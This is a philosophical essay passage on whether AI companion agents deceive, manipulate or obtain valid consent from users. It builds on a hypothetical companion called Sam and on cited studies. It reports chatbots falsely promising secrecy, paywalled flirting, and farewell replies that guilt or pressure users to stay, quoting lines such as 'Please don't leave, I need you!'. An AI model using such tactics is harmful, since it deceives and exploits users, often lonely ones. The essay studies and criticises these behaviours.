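Danaher's main example of a hidden state comes from the legal scholar Margot Kaminski and her colleagues. A social robot turns its eyes away from someone, as a considerate person might, while a concealed camera keeps recording. People stop watching when they look away, so the movement falsely suggests that the robot has stopped watching too.

Danaher takes from Isaac and Bridewell the rule that such a deception may be permissible if it serves some greater good. He thinks a company gathering marketing data could hardly justify its deception this way, though a government trying to prevent a terrorist attack might. But he argues for a stricter rule for companion robots, because their deception is often a betrayal.

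The argument relies on the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin and thick relations. A market exchange is thin because it has a limited purpose and few duties beyond the contract. Friendships and families are thick because a shared history and a sense of belonging hold them together, and their members owe one another loyalty. Betrayal gives the betrayed person good reason to reconsider what such a relation meant, and she can have that reason before she discovers the betrayal. Betrayal typically involves a third party, as an affair does.

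Danaher then argues that people can have thick relations with robots. Companies market some robots as friends and carers, and he thinks they should not be excused from the duties of those roles just because the product is a machine. A robot that shares someone's days, reacts to her and helps her may also create the shared history that makes a relation thick. If the robot hides something that undermines the relation, it betrays her, and other interests excuse this less easily than they might excuse a broken contract.

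He admits that his charge of betrayal, ironically, depends on the claim that a robot's friendliness can be genuine, because if the friendship is fake, there is no thick relation to betray. Margalit himself suggests that only humans have such relations. But critics who think Sam's friendship is a sham can still object to what the company does with it. Donors can likewise object when someone collects money for a charity that doesn't exist, even though there is no charity to betray.

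### A purpose that may lie outside the machine

A covert purpose, unlike the robot's camera, may not be part of the agent. If the company instructs Sam to find out what Mara earns, Sam's friendly manner conceals that instruction, which fits Danaher's third form well enough. But suppose the company tests two versions of Sam, neither with any instruction about income, and keeps the more inquisitive one because its records sell for more. An engineer who examined Sam would find that it was curious, but would find nothing about selling records. The purpose explains why Sam is so curious, yet it appears only in the company's contracts and decisions.

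Read literally, Danaher's third form covers the first arrangement but not the second. Yet in both, Mara makes the same mistake about what her answers are for, and the buyer gets the same record. It would be strange if a company could avoid deception by leaving the purpose out of Sam's instructions and telling only its sales department.

Danaher's wider definition avoids this result because it allows the ulterior end to belong to a third party. He also recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals serve. He names this question after *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano writes love letters to Roxane that she believes are from Christian. For companion agents, then, it makes sense to extend the third form to facts about the whole arrangement, including the company, when the agent's manner leads the user to assume the opposite.

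The charge of betrayal is harder to extend in this way. Danaher says that manufacturers are outsiders to the relation between robot and user, to stop them from claiming the robot's loyalty for themselves. But someone outside a friendship can't straightforwardly betray it. If a firm pays a man to befriend a widow and report on her savings, he betrays her, and the firm has procured the betrayal. If the firm uses a program instead, there is nobody in the middle who could have refused. The better answer comes from Danaher's remark that designers should not shirk the duties that go with the role they have built a robot to fill. If that is right, a company that offers Mara a friend takes on some duty of loyalty to her and breaks it by selling what she confides, whether or not "betrayal" is the right word.

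### Who deceives

Sætra holds that a robot cannot deceive anyone and can only be the tool of someone who does. He compares social robots to elaborate costumes that their designers wear at a masquerade. He thinks a human is always responsible, even for behaviour that nobody could have predicted, because someone chose to make an unpredictable machine. If he is right, the traditional definition of deception needs no change. In case A, the people who run the company know that the answers are for sale, and they have set Sam up in a way that leads Mara to think otherwise.

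Against this, *Are emotional robots deceptive?* suggests that designers mostly aim to help people communicate easily with a robot, rather than to deceive them. That is plausible for displays of emotion, which are the paper's subject. A company in case A could similarly say that it wants Mara's answers and doesn't care what she believes about them. Whether that defence works depends on why the company doesn't tell her. If it keeps quiet because she might stop answering, its plan relies on her false belief.

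Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that deception does not require intention. They focus on the person deceived rather than the deceiver, so a robot can deceive someone if its appearance or behaviour gives her false beliefs, even if nobody meant it to. They hold that such deception is wrong when it harms individuals and society, and they treat who is responsible as a separate question.

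A test of Meta's assistant illustrates the difference between these views. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, report that when they told Meta AI they wanted to share a secret, it answered, "your secret's safe with me." When they asked it to promise, it wrote, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul." They note that employees of chatbot companies may routinely have access to conversations. Meta's plan to base advertising on such chats is also hard to reconcile with the promise.

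This was an illustration, and the researchers warn that a model's replies vary between sessions. They also say that misleading behaviour can emerge without any designer intending it, although differences between platforms suggest that design choices play a part. Nothing shows that Meta asked for the false promise, or that Character.AI asked for its characters' assurances. The promise therefore doesn't prove that Meta deceived anyone on the traditional definition, but on Sharkey and Sharkey's view, users were deceived if they believed it.

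Their view describes the user's situation better, since she came away with a false belief. But their account of when deception is wrong relies on harm, so it has the same problem as in the case of the undiscovered trespasser. If selling Mara's answers hurt nobody, their account could not explain what the company owed *her*. It seems best to accept that people can be deceived by accident, and to judge the deployer by what it intended, knew or should have checked.

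A deployer that wants its users to be mistaken deceives them in the full sense. If it learns that its agent is making false promises and lets them continue, it comes close, and the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan would call this deception by omission. If it had no reason to expect the promises, it is careless at most. Meta had reason to know about this false promise once Joshi and colleagues published their test in May 2026. It had also been warned earlier about a related problem. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* describes the outlet's earlier reporting on Meta chatbots that posed as licensed therapists and made up credentials. That reporting led senators to write to the company.

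### How people judge the three forms

*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024) tested Danaher's categories on 498 people, each of whom read one of three stories. In the first, a household robot tells Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, that her dead husband will be home soon. In the second, a cleaning robot in a holiday rental secretly films a guest. In the third, a shop robot that cannot feel anything complains that carrying a couch will leave it sore, and a worried colleague finds someone else to carry the couch. Participants rated their approval from −100 to 100 and the robot's deceptiveness from 0 to 100. They also said whether anyone else in the story had been deceptive.

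| Story | Average approval | Average deceptiveness | Called the robot deceptive | Said someone else deceived too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about the husband (external state) | 22.7 | 62.4 | 55% | about 20% |
| Secret filming (hidden state) | −74.6 | 78.3 | 73% | about 80% |
| Feigned soreness (superficial state) | −39.3 | 60.4 | 55% | about 25% |

As Danaher would expect, people judged the hidden state most harshly. Most of those who read that story also blamed someone behind the robot, usually the owner or manager of the house and occasionally the programmer. This fits Sætra's view that the robot is a tool, though many participants evidently thought the robot itself was deceptive too. The results fit Danaher's claim about superficial states less well, since over half called the feigned soreness deceptive. They may partly have been reacting to its result, which was that a human had to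 do the robot's work.

The study used only one story for each form, and the stories differ in many other ways. A merciful lie to a confused woman is bound to win more approval than secret filming. People would probably also object to a camera hidden in a smoke alarm, which has no friendly manner, so the score of −74.6 doesn't separate disapproval of the deception from disapproval of the filming. Only 60% of those who read the second story clearly named the recording when asked which behaviour they had been judging. Still, nearly three quarters of the participants called the cleaning robot's behaviour deceptive, even though it told no lie and made no misleading gesture like averting its eyes. It cleaned the house and gave no sign of doing anything else.

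### Silence and common knowledge

A company might insist that Sam merely kept quiet, which can differ from deceiving. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone who doesn't know the capital of Estonia is ignorant, while someone who thinks it is Riga is mistaken, and many philosophers would say that only the second person can have been deceived. A plain weather app that recorded its users' locations without mentioning it might leave them unaware of the recording without deceiving them. They could still complain on grounds of consent or privacy.

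Sam does more than withhold its purpose. Its sympathy, its memory of her sister's illness and its habit of asking about money after a bad day at work all give Mara evidence about why it asks, much as Kant's packed bag gave evidence of a journey. Joshi and colleagues add that the chat format itself suggests a private conversation. The company arranged this evidence, which misleads Mara about Sam's purpose.

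Mara could have a false belief about Sam's purpose without ever thinking about it, just as someone who sits down on a chair believes it will hold her without thinking about it. We could find out by interrupting her and asking why Sam wanted to know about her salary. If she said, "Because I told it I was worried about the rent," she had a belief that was at best incomplete. If she had no idea, she was only ignorant. People in the trial by Zhan and colleagues found friendly questions relevant, so many would probably give an answer like the one about rent.

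The other defence is that everyone knows apps collect data. Philosophers accept that common knowledge can remove deceit. Carson describes two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate the highest price they will pay or the lowest they will take. Each knows that the other does this and knows that the other knows it, so neither is vouching for what he says, and on Carson's account neither is lying. Sætra similarly argues that in markets where sellers normally exaggerate their prices, a buyer who knows the custom has not been betrayed.

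Mara's knowledge is much less specific. Diners know that restaurants want to make money, but they may not know that the waiter gets a bonus for recommending the fish. Similarly, Mara may know that apps collect data without knowing that Sam asks about her salary because a buyer wants the figure. The studies of advertising and training data described earlier found that many people miss even simpler facts about chatbots. The company's silence also weakens its defence. If everyone already knew the purpose of its questions, the company could state it before each one, as in case C, and lose almost nothing. A company that prefers not to presumably expects some users to answer differently if told.

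People who have agreed to be recorded may still not have the recording in mind. Rosero and colleagues recount how test versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum cleaner captured images of people at home, including children and people on the toilet. Contractors labelled the images, and some of the images leaked into social media groups. iRobot confirmed that the people had accepted the recording in their user agreements, but this doesn't show that they expected such pictures.

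The defence does work for some users. Sætra uses the term "partial deception" for cases where people know what a machine is but can't help reacting as though it were alive. Similarly, a user might know exactly what the company does with her answers and still talk to Sam as she would to a friend. She has no false belief about the purpose, so on the traditional definition the company has not deceived her about it, even if it has influenced her in a way that calls for a different objection. The defence could also grow stronger with time. If so many companions sold their users' confidences that everyone came to expect it, the sales would no longer deceive anyone, but users would be no better protected. This is a reason to doubt that deception is the only thing wrong with these sales.

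### The four cases

In case A, the company deceives Mara, provided Sam's manner has led her to assume an innocent reason for its questions and the company relies on that assumption. The accounts differ over whether Sam also deceives her. If she asked Sam whether anyone else would see her answers and it said no, the deception would include a plain falsehood, but the company would be responsible for deceiving her even if she never asked.

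Case B is less certain. The company told the truth in its policy, and if it had wanted to deceive, it could have left the notice out. But a true statement in the policy doesn't correct a false impression created elsewhere, and a company can deceive people by causing them to keep a false belief as well as by giving them a new one. If the company buried the notice because it expected Mara to miss it, the notice is part of the deception. If nobody considered how the lawyers' policy and the designers' instructions for Sam fitted together, the company was merely careless, but Mara may still be deceived in Sharkey and Sharkey's sense.

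Case D is the clearest deception of the four, because the plan depends on Mara's mistake whether or not she belongs to the criminal group. The police may have a justification that the company in case A lacks, but they would still be deceiving her. On Isaac and Bridewell's view, a sufficiently good end could justify the deception. On Danaher's argument, the police would need a stronger justification if they had first let Sam become Mara's friend.

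In case C, the company doesn't deceive Mara about what her answers are for. She may still be mistaken about what it infers from the rest of her conversation, or about whether Sam cares for her. But suppose she understands both, and answers a question about her health because Sam has been kind to her all week and refusing would feel unfriendly. The company has then obtained the answer without deceiving her, so any remaining objection must be to how it used Sam's kindness.

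## When friendly influence becomes manipulation

Mara might answer a question only because refusing Sam would feel unfriendly. Sam may have told her nothing false, in which case any fault must lie in how the company got her to answer. Philosophers discuss such faults as manipulation, roughly influence that is neither force nor honest persuasion.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, includes guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure and threats to withdraw friendship among the familiar tactics of manipulation. A man who sulks until his wife cancels a trip may have told her only the truth, since he really is miserable. People can also manipulate with well-chosen facts. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% of patients survive it than when told that 10% die. Philosophers still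 dispute whether a surgeon who cites the survival rate to make patients more likely to choose the operation is manipulating them.

### Hidden, faulty or careless influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which affects someone's decision in a way she isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. A manipulator usually exploits a weakness in how she decides, such as a bias, a fear or a low mood, and this is more worrying the more closely he tailors it to her. Influence can be open even if she doesn't fully understand its psychology. Smokers, for example, can tell roughly why a cigarette packet carries a frightening picture. But if the drinks industry had bribed officials to print the picture, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers, the smokers could rightly feel manipulated. Mara is in a similar position in case A, because she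 can see Sam's sympathy but not its purpose.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that some manipulation happens in plain view, and borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous, and spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels. Susser and his co-authors would deny that he manipulated her. They would say that if Janice couldn't resist, he coerced her, and if she could, she knowingly gave in to a bad reason. That seems too lenient towards the father. He didn't force Janice, since she was free to go, but he did much more than offer her a bad argument.

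Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to stay hidden, it disappears once a car buyer sees through a salesman's appeal to his pride. The remedy would then seem to be for buyers to become more alert, when salesmen ought to behave better. This objection is less damaging, because Susser and his co-authors also discuss manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person would expect to manipulate people, whether or not a particular buyer falls for them.

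Robert Noggle's account, first published in 1996, sets standards for a person's state of mind: her beliefs should be true, her attention should go to what matters for the choice, and her emotions should suit the situation. Manipulating her means trying to make her fall short of these standards. An agent that tells its user it will be lonely without her invites pity or guilt, which suit the situation only if something will in fact be lonely.

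Noggle originally judged whether influence was manipulative by the influencer's own standards. By that test, Janice's father doesn't manipulate her, because he sincerely thinks she ought to feel dreadful. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, under which he does manipulate her if the trip didn't warrant so much guilt. An objective standard is also easier to apply to Sam, which may have no view about what Mara ought to feel.

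Nagging is a problem for either version. A teenager asks for a new phone every evening for a month, and eventually his father buys it. The father still believes, correctly, that the old phone was good enough, and his irritation is appropriate. Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, counts nagging and charm offensives as ordinary manipulation, and has widened the account to include pressure that gets people to act against their own better judgement. But the father may not have acted against his better judgement, since he may have sensibly decided that some quiet in the evenings was worth the price of a phone.

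Klenk instead defines manipulation by how the manipulator chooses his method. On this view, someone manipulates when he tries to get another person to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether the method he chooses will reveal to her any reasons she has for doing so. We can test this by asking whether he would have used the same method if it had revealed no such reasons. A meditation app's reminders pass this test if the company chose them because they show users why a pause would do them good, but not if it would have sent them even without showing this, because they keep people opening the app.

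This definition applies well to a company that tests several versions of Sam and keeps whichever collects the most answers, since the company need not know why that version works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem with algorithms that test variations of a website and keep those that hold people's attention. Such an algorithm could settle on something we would call manipulation if a person had chosen it. One solution is to blame the designers for taking too little care to prevent this.

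But Klenk's definition is very broad. It covers a man who dresses up for a first date because he wants to be liked, and who would wear the same clothes even if they revealed nothing about whether he was good company. Klenk accepts that much ordinary commerce also counts as manipulative, and replies that manipulation is not always wrong. His reply is consistent, but it means that showing Sam to be manipulative in Klenk's sense would not be enough to show that anyone had wronged Mara.

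Some philosophers conclude that no definition of manipulation will fit every case. Barnhill suggests that, for practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than finding the feature of an influence that prompts the complaint and asking whether that feature is objectionable. The definitions are still useful for finding that feature.

### A blurred selfie

In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How AI Companions Trap Users Through Addictive Design (with Claire Boine)*, the legal scholar Claire Boine discusses how companion apps that are free to start can foster dependency. In a small example from her own test of Replika, the agent offered her a selfie, but the picture was blurred and seeing it required payment.

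The demand for payment was open, so on the hidden-influence account the offer was manipulative only if something else was hidden. A user might take such an offer as a sign that the agent has grown fond of her. If the company sends it to everyone at the same stage of the conversation, she is mistaken, and she will not learn this from the payment screen.

Noggle's standards apply to the user's curiosity and her sense of being singled out. The agent has no body to photograph, so the picture can only be an illustration. Someone who knows this and would enjoy the picture anyway has made no mistake, but someone who pays because turning down a friend's picture seems unkind has probably made one.

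Klenk's test counts most clearly against the blur, which hides what a buyer would need to see to judge whether the picture was worth the money. It is hard to see how a company could have chosen the blur because it reveals reasons to the buyer. A film trailer also leaves out most of the film, but it shows enough for people to decide whether to see the rest.

The Conversation's *I tried the Replika AI companion* describes a more candid sales pitch. After a few sessions, an agent named Hope seemed to the writer to be flirting. When the writer asked about romantic feelings, Hope politely replied that this kind of conversation required a yearly subscription. Unlike the flirting, that reply gave the writer a fair basis for deciding whether to subscribe. If the company designed the flirting to lead people to ask, however, it had begun influencing them before it told them about the subscription.

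### When users say goodbye

The best evidence that companion agents pressure people concerns the end of a conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps. The abstract refers to "real farewells", but the language model GPT-4o played the users. It exchanged four messages with the companion, and the researchers then sent a goodbye chosen at random from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones by tactic.

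PolyBuzz had the highest share of manipulative replies, at 59%, followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.ai (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, had none. The paper's overall figure of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the figure to 31%.

The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 people. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with a companion named Jessie, said goodbye, and received either a neutral reply or a manipulative one taken from the apps. They could then leave or go on chatting for up to ten more minutes. Those who got the neutral reply stayed an average of 16 seconds. The table shows the average times for the other replies and how often each tactic appeared among the apps' manipulative replies. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

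| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Average stay after goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Implying that leaving hurts the agent | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Pressing for an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 98 seconds |
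| Describing physical restraint | "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 13% | 63 seconds |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as before | 3% | Not tested |

People sent up to 14 times as many messages after a manipulative reply, according to the abstract, or about three and a half messages compared with about a quarter of one. Still, every tactic kept people significantly longer than the neutral reply did, and enjoyment didn't explain why. People who received the reply with a hint stayed out of curiosity. Anger led people to write more after all five replies, but not to stay longer. Guilt didn't explain either effect, perhaps because 15 minutes is too short for people to feel they owe Jessie anything.

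The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people wrote back. In three quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and 43% of the people replied politely. One person offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST", even after Jessie had grabbed them by the arm. Others were less patient, including one who asked, "Are you threatening me?"

In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. In a fourth, 1,137 people read a goodbye and one of the replies. They rated all five manipulative replies as more manipulative than a neutral one. This counts against defining manipulation as hidden influence, at least if the definition is meant to match how people use the word, because a companion that begs someone to stay hides very little. The begging and the restraint also made people more inclined to give up the app,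 warn others about it and hold the company liable. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer the hint, which kept people longest and had none of these effects.

These experiments show that a single sentence from a program can keep people in a conversation they have decided to leave, usually for a minute or two. They don't show that companies intended this, and De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies came from developers' instructions, training or neither. On several of the apps, the companions were characters, some written by other users, and a character written as a jealous lover might grab someone's arm because that fits the role. The tactics also depend on the user saying goodbye, which people did in only about 12% to 23% of the real conversations the researchers examined, though in more than half of the longest ones.

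The results also don't show that such pressure extracts personal data. The researchers measured seconds, messages and words, but not what people revealed about themselves, and many of the extra messages were just users saying goodbye again. A company that wanted personal information might do better not to press users to stay, since in the trial by Zhan and colleagues, chatbots that openly pressed for information made people guarded, while sympathetic ones did not.

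### Friends, advertisers and therapists

People use warmth to influence one another all the time. Friends flatter each other into applying for jobs, therapists cultivate a sympathetic manner so that patients will talk, and advertisers sell soap with smiling families. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation and deception pervade human life, often harmlessly, and that courtship may even require them. If she is right, a critic of companion agents has to find something wrong with Sam's warmth beyond its being manipulative or deceptive.

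Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, which vary between relationships. Therapy fits this account well. Patients come to talk about painful things, and a warm manner helps them do it. But suppose a therapist used the same manner to find out which patients had savings, for the benefit of a brother who sold investments. The patients would have a serious complaint, even if the therapist never gave them bad advice.

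Viewers usually know that the smiling family in an advertisement is there to sell them something, just as diners accept a waiter's cheerfulness as part of the service. Knowing this helps protect them from being manipulated. Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, argues that users lose this protection when a companion slips an undisclosed promotion into an affectionate conversation. The user reasonably thinks that the exchange is personal, so she isn't as sceptical as she would be in a shop. The same argument applies to covert profiling, where there isn't even a product for her to be sceptical about.

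An agent's manipulation is hardest to distinguish from the pressure friends put on each other. A friend who says "Stay for one more drink" is using affection as pressure, and hardly anyone minds. Monti et al. (2026) argue that Replika invites people to engage emotionally where reciprocity is structurally impossible. A friend who asks for another hour gives up an hour too. But a lack of reciprocity can't be all that is wrong, since patients don't expect their therapists to confide in them. It seems more important that a decent friend will stop asking after learning that the other person has an exam in the morning. An agent designed to keep people talking will continue unless its deployer has also designed it to stop. The results for Flourish suggest that deployers can do this.

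### Personalization, scale and loneliness

An agent that remembers a year of conversations can tailor its appeals to one person. If Sam has a record that Mara panics about money, it can use that to help her, by explaining a bill gently, or against her, by asking about her salary when she is least guarded. Joel Rudinow's analysis of manipulation, one of the earliest in philosophy, defines it partly as playing on a person's supposed weakness, and a detailed record makes weaknesses easier to find.

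The abstract of *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives a reason to object that does not depend on autonomy. Manipulation replaces a person's choice about their own life with the choice of an outsider who probably knows less about it. Knowing how to get an answer from Mara doesn't tell a company whether answering would be good for her, even if it has a year of her conversations and perhaps knows the time of night when she is most likely to give in. Manipulation doesn't require personalization, since the hint of "one more thing" kept people from leaving when they had known Jessie for only five minutes.

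The AI Accountability Lab reports that the number of active companion apps has grown from 16 in 2022 to at least 337. A company that manipulates a million people wrongs far more people than a bullying uncle does, but manipulating the others doesn't make what it does to Mara any worse. Scale does weaken the company's excuses, because with a million users it can compare two versions of a message and count how many people stay, answer or pay. The uncle may not realize that he is playing on anyone's guilt, but a company that has made this comparison can't plead ignorance of the effect.

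Loneliness matters more, because a lonely user has more to lose by offending Sam and fewer people to ask whether its questions are odd. She may also gain more from talking to it. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research, which found that AI companions relieve loneliness by making people feel heard. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) describes growing evidence that emotionally expressive conversations with chatbots can instead increase loneliness, foster dependence and reduce social life offline. The effects may differ over time or between people, and cause is hard to establish because lonely people may be more likely to seek out a companion.

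Offering company to lonely people is therefore not manipulative in itself, just as selling bread to hungry people is not. But a baker who waits until a man is starving and then asks for his watch in exchange for bread is exploiting him. A deployer does something similar if it uses a person's loneliness to get information she would otherwise keep to herself. It does worse if it tries to keep her lonely, for example by having Sam discourage her from visiting her sister because she talks to Sam less afterwards.

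A deployer might also prolong her dependence without any such plan. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) points out that relationships with companions have no natural endpoint, and offers hypotheses, for others to test, that link such traits to reduced autonomy. The farewell experiments did not compare lonely participants with others, so they can't show how much loneliness adds to the pressure.

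### Manipulation in the four cases

In case A, the company manipulates Mara on all three accounts if it gave Sam a sympathetic manner because sympathy gets answers. She can't see what the sympathy is for, she has a false belief about why Sam asks, and the company would have chosen the same manner whether or not that manner showed her any reason to answer. Most of this overlaps with the charge of deception, but Mara would still have a complaint of manipulation if she had guessed about the sale and found Sam's appeals too hard to refuse.

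The buried notice in case B matters only on the hidden-influence account. Mara could have read the policy, so the company can say that she could easily have become aware of its purpose. But even a careful reader wouldn't learn from the policy which of Sam's questions served the sale. The notice changes nothing on the other two accounts, because Sam asks in the same way and Mara answers with the same mistaken idea of why Sam is asking.

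Case D resembles case A, but with a better purpose. If Mara belongs to the group, she may have an excellent moral reason to tell the police what she knows, but Sam's sympathy doesn't reveal that reason to her, so Klenk's definition still applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Many philosophers would say that this is justified, but that the interrogator should use an honest method if one would work as well. The police in case D have a weaker justification, because they don't yet know whether Mara has done anything.

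In case C, Sam explains the purpose of each question, and Mara can refuse without penalty. If that is all that happens, it is hard to call the trade manipulative without saying the same of every polite request. But the company could disclose its purpose and still hide its method. Suppose it has found that users are most likely to agree just after talking about a death in the family, and has Sam save its health questions for those moments. Each explanation would be accurate, but Mara would not know why Sam asked when it did. This influence is hidden, and it also fails Klenk's test, because the company chose the timing to get users to agree.

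Mara might also agree because she worries that refusing would hurt Sam. By Noggle's standards, that worry is misplaced if Sam has no feelings to hurt, and the company manipulates her if it encourages the worry. Such worries are plausible, given how many people were polite to Jessie after fifteen minutes.

The philosopher Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself, and that wrongful cases are wrong only because they infringe some independent right. On her view, the company's manipulation wrongs Mara only if it infringes one of her rights. In case C the company told Mara the truth about the sale and she agreed to it, so it did not wrong her by deceiving her about the sale or hiding it. But many medical ethicists hold that manipulation can invalidate a patient's consent. If the same is true here, the company may not have gotten valid permission to sell Mara's answers, even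 though it asked openly, because it timed its questions to her grief.

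## What users consent to

In case C, Sam explains what the company wants an answer for, and Mara gives it. Whether she has permitted the sale depends on whether her consent is valid, meaning that she gives it freely, competently and with enough understanding. Valid consent turns an act that would otherwise wrong someone into one that doesn't, and it is most of the difference between surgery and assault. *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (Dougherty 2013) defines valid consent as the consent a person needs to avoid wronging someone by violating one of her rights. This definition relies on a theory that people have rights over their bodies and property, and that by consenting they waive particular rights for particular people. For example, a customer can let a hairdresser cut her hair but not stroke her hand, and she can withdraw her consent halfway through.

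Someone who uses a companion agent agrees to talk to it, and may separately agree to let the company store her words and to let it use them for some further purpose. A caller to a helpline agrees to talk, but not necessarily to be recorded. If she accepts a recording for staff training, she still hasn't agreed to let the charity broadcast it. Mara's consent to storage is fairly easy to infer, because she likes Sam to remember her sister's illness, and it needs a record to do that. But neither talking to Sam nor wanting it to remember implies that she consents to the sale of her words.

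In case A, the company can't defend the sale by pointing to Mara's consent, because nobody asked her about it. This conclusion doesn't depend on any theory of deception. It is harder to say whether hiding the planned sale also invalidated the permission she did give, which was to keep a record of what she said. If it did, the company wronged her as soon as it stored her first answer, even if it never found a buyer.

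### Deal breakers

Philosophers have debated deceit and consent mainly in connection with sex. Dougherty argues that a person has not validly consented if she was deceived about a deal breaker, meaning a fact that would have led her to refuse had she known it, however trivial it seems to anyone else. He therefore rejects the common view that lying about one's job or income to get someone into bed is only a minor wrong.

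In one of Dougherty's arguments, Aisha wants to leave her Chihuahua in the flat of a friend who loathes Chihuahuas, so she tells him it is a Great Dane, and he gives her his key. When he comes home to a Chihuahua, she can't defend herself by saying that he agreed to admit her dog. The same defence would fail if she had only suspected that he might object and lied just in case. A company that hides its agent's purpose is closer to this second case, since it seldom knows which of its users would mind.

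Dougherty argues that people waive only the rights they intend to waive, and that their intentions have limits they never put into words. Someone who agrees to take in a dog does not intend to admit one with rabies, even if he never thinks about rabies. In case A, then, if Mara would have refused had she known about the sale, her permission to keep her answers did not cover keeping them for a buyer, and the company had no valid consent to record them at all. If she would have told Sam anyway, her consent to the recording stands, though she still hasn't agreed to the sale.

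In *How not to think about the ethics of deceiving into sex*, Manson (2017) replies that deal breakers can be weak or strong. A woman who would rather not sleep with older men, but might have made an exception for a charming one who dyed his hair, has a weak deal breaker. A devout woman who would rather die than sleep with someone outside her religion has a strong one. Manson argues that deceit makes consent less voluntary by degrees, and invalidates consent only when the deceit hides a strong deal breaker. He does not say exactly where the threshold lies, and points out that threats raise the same difficulty.

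On this view, the result in case A depends on the user. If Mara would have given the company her income in return for a free month, the deal breaker was weak and her consent to the recording is still valid. If she would never knowingly have let strangers buy facts about her health, the deal breaker was strong and her consent is not valid. A company with a million users would have valid consent from some of them and not from others, and hiding the sale would have made it hard to find out which.

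Manson also denies that a person permits only what she would have agreed to with full knowledge. He imagines a woman who often sees a man called Bob wandering the streets at night in thin, shabby clothes, and leaves out a parcel of warm clothes with his name on it. Bob takes it, though he is a well-paid professor who dresses carelessly. She would not have left the parcel had she known, but he hasn't wronged her, because she gave the clothes to Bob on a false assumption, not to whoever was homeless. The company might say that Mara also gave it her answers on a false assumption. But Bob did nothing to make the woman think he was homeless, whereas the company chose Sam's manner. Manson also accepts that consent fails when someone agrees to one type of act and gets another. Selling a person's answers is a different act from remembering them, so on his view the company has no permission to sell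 them.

Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, accept Dougherty's verdict but not his explanation. They discuss a case in which Courtney lets Candace store antique skis in her basement. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty's account implies that Courtney's consent was invalid even though Candace is blameless, which Bromwich and Millum find implausible. They add that the account would oblige people to look for each other's deal breakers and would turn many ordinary regrets into evidence that consent was missing.

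Their alternative separates what the person asking must disclose from what the person agreeing must understand. They argue that deceit spoils consent because it lets the person asking control the decision. Suppose Yadira tells Dashawn she is collecting for refugee children, then keeps the fifty dollars he gives her. She knows the truth would have stopped him, so she has controlled his decision as surely as if she had threatened him. Silence can have the same effect when it implies something false, as when a doctor lists a drug's side effects but leaves out a serious one.

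Case A closely resembles the false charity. Sam appears to ask for Mara's sake, but the answers go to someone else. If the company hides the sale because users might refuse, it has reason to think that some of them would refuse if they knew, and if Mara is one of them, her consent to the recording is invalid. Bromwich and Millum also reject Manson's degrees. A deceived woman would take no comfort in hearing that the truth wouldn't have mattered to her in a slightly different life, since she was deceived in this one. That seems right about whether she has a complaint, though the strength of a deal breaker might affect how serious the complaint is.

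The accounts disagree when nobody has hidden anything. Suppose Character.AI did not consider selling its users' chats until it ran out of money, and one user would never have confided in a character had she foreseen the sale. On Dougherty's account, she did not validly consent, because she never intended to allow the sale. Bromwich and Millum's account treats her consent as valid because the company was not concealing a plan. *Deception and Consent*, Dougherty's later survey of the field, describes the choice as between starting from what the person agreeing must be aware of and starting from the duties of the person asking. The choice matters less for covert purposes, since a deployer knows what purpose it has given its agent.

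### Accepting a policy unread

In case B, the company can point to a policy that Mara accepted. People sometimes validly accept terms they haven't read. A diner who orders the set menu without asking what is on it agrees to whatever a restaurant of that kind might reasonably serve, but not to pay for another table's meal. Similarly, Mara accepts the ordinary terms of a companion app, but hardly the sale of what she confides, which a reasonable person would expect to hear about separately.

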